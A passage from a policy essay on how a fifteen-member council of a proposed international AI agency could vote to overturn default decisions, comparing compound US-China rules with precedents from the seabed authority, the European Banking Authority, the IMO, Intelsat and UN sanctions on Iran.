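A plain threshold of seven has a different flaw, because seven members could overturn a decision that the other eight support. A better rule would require at least seven objections and more objections than votes to keep the decision. China's side could then win by seven to six if two members abstained, but the American bloc could not win with its six votes alone, even if every other member abstained.

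### A compound rule

A treaty could also give the United States and China a special role without giving either a veto. Under a compound rule, a decision would be overridden if both objected, or if at least *q* members objected, including at least one of the two.

Suppose *q* is eight. The table compares the compound rule with a plain threshold of eight in the same fifteen-member council.

| Who objects | Plain threshold of 8 | Compound rule |
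|---|---|---|
| Only the United States and China | Decision stands | Decision falls |
| The United States and its 5 allies | Decision stands | Decision stands |
| The United States, its 5 allies and 2 uncommitted members | Decision falls | Decision falls |
| China, its 3 allies and 4 uncommitted members | Decision falls | Decision falls |
| Everyone except the United States and China | Decision falls | Decision stands |

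The two powers jointly control the outcome when they agree. A decision falls if both object, whatever the others want, and stands if neither does, because annulment requires an objection from at least one of them. When only one objects, annulment takes eight votes in all, as under the plain rule. Neither bloc can annul a decision alone, because even the larger has only six votes. Neither can protect one alone, because the members outside the larger bloc have nine. The compound rule therefore works with the same thresholds as the plain one, seven to nine.

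Under a plain threshold, the two blocs together have ten votes, enough to overturn a decision if the allies vote with the two governments. The compound rule lets the two governments overturn a decision together even if no ally votes with them.

This leaves the other thirteen states with influence only when the two powers disagree. If the secretariat lowered the monitoring threshold so that universities in India and France had to report many more training runs, all thirteen could object and the change would still stand if Washington and Beijing supported it. The two powers could also cancel a stricter training limit that the other thirteen wanted for their own safety.

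The treaty could soften the first of these problems by letting eleven of the thirteen overturn a decision without either power's support. This would rarely happen, because at least six of the eight allies would have to break with their leaders. It would not give either power a block, because an extra way to overturn decisions makes them harder to protect, and no bloc has the eleven members needed to use it alone. No similar rule would solve the second problem without weakening the powers' joint control over decisions they both reject.

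These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the agency needs both powers to carry out a decision. For example, a training ceiling that both reject would probably fail under any voting rule. The drawbacks are much harder to justify for a finding about a model sold worldwide, because users in the other thirteen countries face the same danger.

### How existing organisations divide the power to block

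Five existing or past voting systems illustrate these choices. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a default rule that is very hard to override. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* gives the Authority's council 36 members. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters each have a chamber of four members. The developing states that hold the other seats form a fourth chamber.

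When the authority's technical commission recommends a company's plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If the council does not decide, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. No chamber can reject a plan alone, but two members of a four-member chamber can save one, because the other two are not a majority. Blocking an ordinary decision takes three members of such a chamber. Saving a recommended plan is therefore easier than blocking most other council decisions, so the default favours mining over caution.

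An AI treaty should not put the United States and China in a chamber of their own if overriding a decision requires a majority in every chamber. Both countries would have to agree for that chamber to reach a majority, so either could block an override alone, as in a two-member council.

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, had to deal with a larger group of countries inside the EU's banking union, which share the European Central Bank as a supervisor, and a smaller group outside it. Schammo explains in *Differentiated Integration and the Single Supervisory Mechanism* that Britain, then an EU member outside the banking union, feared that the larger group would vote as a bloc.

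The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) covered cases where a panel found that a national supervisor had broken EU law. The panel's decision would stand unless a majority of all members rejected it, including at least three from euro countries and three from non-euro countries. The Commission wanted to stop the euro countries from blocking action against one of their own. But either group could still protect a decision if it was united, because rejection required three of that group's votes.

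The rule now in force, by contrast, lets either group annul a decision alone. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a decision stands unless a majority of either group objects within eight working days. Only six countries remain outside the banking union, so four supervisors could be enough to annul one. Any three objections also stop a decision from taking effect by default, and it then needs a majority in both groups. Schammo criticised the changes made when the banking union began as short-sighted, because they gave too little thought to how the authority would function. A two-member council would have to choose between the proposal and the present rule, with governments in place of groups.

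Under the main safety treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), an amendment to most of the technical rules normally takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of governments, or from governments that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's *Conventions* reports that amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. An earlier version of the treaty required governments to accept amendments explicitly, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect.

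The organisation's pollution treaty has a similar rule. One change to its ship-inspection scheme drew no objections and took effect on 1 March 2008, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*. But governments in the organisation's committees approve these amendments before the objection period begins, so the lack of objections is unsurprising. A secretariat acting on its own would probably meet more resistance.

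Neither test would suit an AI council. More than a third of fifteen members means at least six, so the American bloc could annul a decision alone. No country's merchant fleet comes close to half of the world's tonnage, but if the treaty counted computing capacity instead, any country with half of the world's AI chips could annul a decision without allies.

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, gave more votes to members that used the system more. Under its early rules, important decisions needed American approval plus 12.5% of the votes from other members. According to Forethought, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days for some decisions, so that European countries could not delay them indefinitely.

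The rules that replaced these in 1973 capped any one member at 40% of the votes. Under Article IX of the agreement, available from Japan's space agency JAXA, an important decision passes if it has the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. Under the first rule alone, a member with 40% could block a decision by itself, because the others would have only 60%. The second rule means that member needs three allies to block. Intelsat's decisions needed votes in favour to pass, but a treaty could use the same pair of rules for overrides.

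The Security Council's arrangement for Iran shows most clearly the risk of letting one state protect a default by itself. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions, but any participant could report a serious breach. If the council did not then pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old ones returned, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025). Any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back, even if the other fourteen council members disagreed.

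France, Germany and Britain reported a breach, and on 19 September 2025 the council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to Mishra (2025). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

The sanctions returned, and Russia and China could not overturn that decision, but they were still able to obstruct it. They dispute whether the return was legal. Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they tried to stop the council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions, and lost by eleven votes to two. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that by September the committee still had no chair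 and no expert panel.

| System | What the default or proposal needs | Who can annul alone | Who can protect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed authority, recommended plans | Stands unless two-thirds reject it, with a majority in every chamber | No chamber | Two members of a four-member chamber |
| Maritime safety amendments | Stands unless over a third of governments, or half of world tonnage, object | A bloc that passes either test | Only a bloc with two-thirds of governments and over half of tonnage |
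| Banking authority, 2012 proposal | Stands unless a majority reject it, with three votes from each group | Neither group | Either group |
| Banking authority, present rule | Stands unless a majority of either group object | Either group | Neither group |
| Intelsat from 1973 | No default: needs four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | Not applicable; no member can block alone | Not applicable; no member can pass a decision alone |
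| UN sanctions on Iran | Return unless nine members vote to keep them lifted, with no veto | No member | Any permanent member |

### A threshold for each kind of act

The suggestions below assume a council of fifteen members, with an American bloc of six and a Chinese bloc of four. The formula gives the range for councils of other sizes.

| Default decision | What it should take to overturn it |
|---|---|
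| Judgement that a model is dangerous | 8 members |
| Yearly or urgent cut in the training ceiling | The United States and China together, or 8 members including one of them, or 11 of the other 13 |
| Severity rating of an incident | At least 7 members, if they outnumber those who vote to keep the rating |
| Finding that a state's paperwork is missing | A majority of members entitled to vote |
| Urgent inspection | A majority of members entitled to vote |
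| Pause on one training run | 9 members in the first week, then at least 7 if they outnumber those who vote to keep it |
| Temporary limit on a class of systems | At least 7 members, if they outnumber those who vote to keep it |

A judgement about a model has no automatic consequences, so the two powers don't need a special role. A threshold of eight votes would still work if one bloc grew to seven. Other default decisions, such as compensation payments and duties to share data after an incident, could use the same threshold.

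The compound rule is best suited to the training ceiling. The ceiling mostly limits developers in the United States and China, and the agency could hardly enforce it if both countries objected. Joint control by the two also does limited harm to other countries, because overturning a cut only restores the old ceiling, and raising it further would still need a positive vote.

Many members will have no stake in a particular incident and may abstain, so the rule for overriding a rating has to allow for abstentions. A wrong override would also do little harm, because the secretariat would already have warned governments and its reasons would remain public.

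The accused state cannot vote on its own missing paperwork, so fourteen members vote and a majority is eight. The vote on an urgent inspection may exclude both the requesting and the inspected state, leaving thirteen members and a majority of seven. If these two are the United States and China, their blocs shrink to five and three. The three-quarters rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention would then require ten votes to stop the inspection. The five American allies could keep it going by themselves, because the other members would have only eight votes, but those eight could stop it if the threshold were seven.

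The threshold for overturning a pause should fall over time, as Intelsat's did. In the first week, the secretariat is still repeating its tests, and overturning a correct order could let a dangerous run finish. Requiring nine votes is therefore reasonable, even though a single abstention among the uncommitted members would let the American bloc protect the pause for that week. After that, the lower threshold makes it easier to end a pause that the new tests do not support. A limit on a whole class of systems should have the lower threshold from the start, because it disrupts many more people.

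The same formula applies to positive votes. A bloc can pass a proposal alone if it has *q* votes, and can block one alone if the others have fewer than *q*. If the council needs two-thirds of the votes cast to penalise a state, the American bloc can protect an ally. With the ally excluded, the bloc still has five of the fourteen votes, and the other nine make up 64%, which is short of two-thirds. China's bloc would be too small to protect one of its own allies this way. Two-thirds may still be right for penalties, because a wrongly imposed penalty can do lasting harm, but China would have good reason to ask for a majority of eight or for equal blocs.

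## Whether the United States and China would accept being overruled

Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China a veto each because they think no agreement can work without both. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without the rest of the world would probably gain a couple of years. An agency that gave both a veto could at least monitor chips in both countries, while one that drove either away could do very little. Either country could also leave later, so a voting rule that one of them strongly opposed might not last.

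### The veto and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States, should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union replied that governments should first ban and destroy atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and that the veto should stay.

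The commission endorsed the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The United States would have lost much less by giving up the veto, because in 1946 it could expect a friendly majority in almost every UN body. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan, thought the no-veto clause did more harm than good. If a great power started building bombs in breach of the treaty, the others would have to consider war whatever the voting rule.

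The plan might have failed even without the dispute over the veto, because Moscow also objected to foreign control of its industry and was already working on its own bomb. In December 1946, however, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the work of the inspection commissions. The Soviet Union was therefore willing, at least in words, to give up a veto over routine work while still insisting on one over punishment.

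### What each gains when the other cannot block

A veto that protects a government from the agency also protects its rival. Under the November draft, either China or the United States could refuse to let inspectors into a suspected site. A government that fears its rival's models more than it fears inspections should prefer a rule under which neither country can block them.

Both governments have agreed before to rules under which they could be overruled. Each ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its default rule for challenge inspections, in April 1997. Both also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where no member can block a ruling by itself. But when Congress passed the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty, it let the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception that the treaty doesn't contain.

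### American objections to international bodies

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed forty experts to its new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the related dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel can only give advice. Inquirer reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it. The United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", so it is unclear whether it would accept expert findings from a body it had helped to design.

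In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks. American officials said the amendments would give the organisation too much influence over domestic health policy. The amendments applied by default from September 2025 to members that had not opted out in time. The rejection was lawful because the regulations let each member opt out, but an AI treaty could hardly let members opt out of a ceiling on training.

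The most direct American challenge to a default rule was over the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework, which would charge large ships for emissions above set limits. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes how American diplomats walked out of the talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the plan. Sixty-three delegations endorsed the plan anyway.

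That October, Washington proposed that the framework should bind governments only if they opted in after the vote (Wittels, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*, 2025). Normally such an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. According to the shipowners' association BIMCO, in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), the rules contained fixed dates that assumed automatic acceptance, so waiting for governments to opt in could have delayed them indefinitely. Many states supported the American proposal and others insisted on the usual procedure, but the committee never voted on it. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 (Waterways Journal, 2025).

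The 2026 session ended on 4 December, again without a decision. Governments approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026) and will return to the matter next year (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). A carbon price can now start in 2029 at the earliest, and the first compliance year could be 2030 (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

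The default rule never applied, because the United States attacked the framework while it still needed votes. Many supporters blamed American and Saudi pressure for the delay, but Waterways Journal found broad opposition in the delegates' speeches.

President Trump has said that "there will be no global taxes" while he is in office. Zaritsky and Patrick infer that Washington objects less to taxing ships than to a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. The reported American conditions fit this inference. According to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), the US delegation could accept a 2029 start for a deal without a carbon tax or a central fund, and told the meeting that the organisation "is not the World Bank". If the inference is right, a limit on AI training would meet less resistance than the shipping charge, because it raises no money.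 A shared fund to compensate paused developers might meet more. But money was probably not the only objection, because the proposal to replace automatic acceptance was aimed at the default rule itself.

### What American courts would enforce

Even a willing president would have trouble giving legal force to some of the agency's decisions. The main precedent is *NRDC v. EPA*, which arose from the Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The treaty lets its members exempt uses they agree are critical. According to the court's opinion (Randolph, 2006, *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Environ. Prot. Agency*), in March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year, of which 1,283 were to come from existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA),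 arguing that the EPA's rule ignored conditions in the members' decisions, including how to count those stocks.

The federal appeals court in Washington held that the members' decisions were "not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. In a passage quoted in *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, the court reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. The ruling did not release the United States from its duties to other countries.

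The holding in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* was narrow. Judge Edwards, concurring, stressed that the members' decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting it, and that the treaty's clause on exemptions was only an "agreement to agree". He left open whether judgments of an international tribunal would bind American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not automatically bind them. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the Harvard Law Review, calls the constitutional position unsettled. It argues that judges should treat a transfer of power to an international body like a transfer to an American agency, a kind of transfer they had hardly ever struck down.

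These cases favour decisions that follow from the treaty's own text. A yearly cut in the training ceiling that applies a ratified formula, with a fixed maximum, would be legally safer than a power to set whatever limit seems wise. It would be safest for Congress to pass a law before the treaty took effect, ordering an American agency to turn each cut into a domestic rule. Congress would have to word the law carefully. In the Clean Air Act, it told the EPA to follow a methyl bromide schedule no stricter than the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A similar clause for AI would leave the American ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP however far the international one fell. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

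For emergency pauses to work, national governments need the power to stop a company within hours. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the US government can act that fast when it wants to. An order issued at an international agency's request would still need a legal basis that could survive a challenge from the developer.

### China in court and at the WTO

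China has rejected a ruling against it when it thought its territory was at stake. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration over the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. China refused to take part and argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis. China's foreign ministry declared the award "null and void", and Chinese ships have continued to patrol the disputed waters.

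The United States has behaved similarly. Edwards describes how it withdrew from an International Court of Justice case over its support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court ruled in 1986 that this support broke international law, and Congress then approved more of it.

China has a better record on trade. After losing a WTO case in 2014 over its limits on rare earth exports, it removed the quotas in January 2015 and the export duties that May. Other cases took much longer. The WTO ruled in 2012 that China had discriminated against foreign payment-card companies, but it did not let American Express process domestic payments until 2020. Chinese officials said they had complied, while American trade officials accused China of changing the rules but keeping the policy in practice.

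China's official statements on AI support international rules but also strongly assert national sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for respecting national sovereignty and giving every country an equal voice, whatever its size or political system. In the February debate on the UN panel, China's representative asked the experts to make help for developing countries a "core issue". Neither statement mentions foreign inspectors or a limit that could apply over Beijing's objection.

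China's actions show some willingness to risk losing a vote. The new AI organisation in Shanghai can make decisions by a two-thirds majority, and China has no veto, though none of the organisation's known functions would let it restrain a Chinese company. China also backs the Net-Zero Framework, according to Carbon Brief, even though it would apply by default and cost some Chinese shipowners money. It is reasonable to infer that Beijing will accept being overruled on commerce much sooner than on security, though China has not stated this as its position. American conduct in Nicaragua and at the WTO before 2017 fits this pattern. A training ceiling affects both commerce and security, since the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a tool for attacking power grids.

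### How a state can defeat a default rule

A government can disable a default rule without winning a vote on any ruling, as the United States did at the WTO. A losing state may appeal before a ruling takes effect, and the ruling is then on hold until the appeal is decided. The appeals body has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every one, complaining that the judges had missed deadlines, reviewed facts they should have left alone and treated earlier rulings as precedent. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and by the end of 2020 there were none. A losing state can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

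A state that loses a case at the World Trade Organization can now block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no members. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the EU over nickel exports. The default rule is unchanged, but each losing government has in effect regained a veto. China, the EU and some other WTO members have joined a substitute appeals system, but the United States has not.

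An AI treaty could let the director-general stay until a successor takes over, and let a deputy step in automatically if the post falls vacant. If the council did not fill the post within ninety days, an outsider such as the UN secretary-general could choose someone from a shortlist. A similar rule let the South China Sea case continue after China refused to name an arbitrator, because the president of the law of the sea tribunal named one instead. But Chinese officials then attacked the arbitral tribunal's legitimacy, partly because that president was Japanese. A director-general who stayed years past their term could face the same kind of attack.

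A government can also stop paying. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. The United States stopped paying dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 and left the World Health Organization in January 2026 owing about $260 million. If the shares in an AI agency were similar, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the loss of American dues for about four and a half years, or of both countries' dues for a little over two. The treaty could suspend the vote of a state that is two years behind on its dues, as the UN Charter does. That penalty works on small countries that value their vote, but UNESCO suspended the American vote in 2013 and received no payment for another decade. The agency could instead charge a fee for each declared chip, though the US government might call it another global tax.

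A state's refusal to admit inspectors is harder to remedy. The agency could install monitoring equipment in declared data centres beforehand, and a state's permission to start new training runs could lapse for as long as it kept inspectors out. These measures work only on a government that wants to stay within the treaty, since one that has decided to break it can disconnect the equipment and train without permission. Pressure can also make matters worse, as it did in 2025, when Iran responded by cancelling its inspection agreement.

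Finally, a government can leave the treaty. The treaty could require two years' notice, keep inspectors in place during that time, and commit the remaining members to stop selling chips to a state that left. A ban would hurt China more than the United States, since American companies design most of the best chips, but it would still hurt the United States, because a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips with Dutch machines. A state that believed it was close to a decisive advantage, however, might not wait two years or care about future chip supplies.

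### Comparing the veto with the alternatives

The table uses the earlier council of fifteen, with an American bloc of six and a Chinese bloc of four, and the same illustrative odds for the uncommitted members.

| Who objects to a default decision | Individual veto | Simple majority (8 votes) | Compound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American bloc, while China's supports it | Falls | Falls in 81% of cases | Falls in 81% of cases |
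| The Chinese bloc, while America's supports it | Falls | Falls in 19% of cases | Falls in 19% of cases |
| Both governments | Falls | Falls if six others join them | Falls |
| Neither government | Stands | Falls if eight others object | Stands unless eleven others object |

Under a veto, each government can stop every decision it dislikes but can never keep one that the other dislikes. A simple original calculation shows when it should prefer to give that up. Let *x* be the value a government puts on stopping a decision it opposes, and *y* the value it puts on keeping a decision that its rival opposes. Suppose the two kinds of dispute are equally common. A veto is then worth *x*. If the government wins a share *r* of both kinds under a majority rule, that rule is worth *r*(*x* + *y*). It is better than the veto when:

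*y*/*x* > (1 − *r*)/*r*

For the United States, *r* is 0.81, so majority rule is better if it values restraining China at least a quarter as much as its own freedom to refuse. For China, *r* is 0.19, so it would have to value restraining the United States more than four times as much as its own freedom. China would be right to see this as a repeat of the Baruch Plan. If each bloc had five votes, each would win half of its disputes and would gain from majority rule if it valued restraining its rival more than its own freedom to refuse.

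The United States might need a somewhat better chance than China, because it has more to lose from limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. China is behind, so it may value restraining the leader more than the freedom it would give up.

The American advantage may also not exist. In the vote on the UN panel, most of America's allies voted against the United States. If Britain and France became uncommitted, the United States and China would each have a bloc of four and need four of the remaining seven members, so each would win half the time. The uncommitted members would then face strong pressure. ABC News reports that the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the shipping charge. A secret ballot would protect the uncommitted members, but their citizens could not see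 how they voted.

Under the compound rule, the United States and China nearly always get their way when they agree, which should matter to a government that has just lost a vote by 117 to 2. The rule doesn't improve either government's chances against the other. The best offer to both would therefore combine the compound rule for the training ceiling with blocs of roughly equal size, though no treaty can guarantee that allies will stay loyal.

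Averages may not persuade either government, however. A leader might give up a good chance of restraining a rival to avoid even a small chance of having inspectors read military files. This is the best argument for still requiring a positive vote for the most intrusive acts, even if routine decisions take effect by default. If either government would refuse to join without a veto, a treaty that gives both of them vetoes, with a set date for members to reconsider them, would be better than no treaty.

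### Starting with findings and ratings

Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages. For its first two years, an agency with default rules could issue only evaluation findings and incident ratings, with no legal consequences beyond notices to governments. It could then add findings about missing paperwork, and later the yearly cut in the ceiling and emergency pauses. At the start, a government that lost a dispute would be embarrassed but would not have to stop a training run.

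The early stages would also give governments evidence of the secretariat's accuracy, which they could only guess at before. If it published fifty findings and repeat tests confirmed forty-seven, the 95% range for its true accuracy would be about 84% to 98%, so an accuracy of 80% would be unlikely. In the earlier example, raising the accuracy from 80% to 90% more than doubled how much damage a wrong act could do before a default rule became the worse choice. But governments would learn little from a good record on test scores about whether the secretariat could judge secret evidence about a hidden data centre.

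Each new stage needs a rule for starting it. If both powers must agree each time, either can keep the agency advisory forever. If later stages begin automatically unless the council overrides them, governments that dislike the final stage have a reason not to sign. One compromise is to fix the dates in the treaty and allow postponements of one year at a time under the compound rule. The United States might reject even the first stage, since it voted against a UN panel that has less power.

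The current talks between the two countries are a more promising sign, though a limited one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing them in almost the same words. China has since called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs. It notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

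The talks show that both governments see some value in discussing AI risks and warning each other of incidents. They provide no evidence that either would let other countries decide a dispute, because neither can be outvoted in a dialogue. As a modest next step, both could rate the same past incident, such as the Medicare breach, on a shared scale and compare their reasons. If they could not accept a common rating for an incident that is already public and did little direct harm, they would be unlikely to let a secretariat pause a training run.
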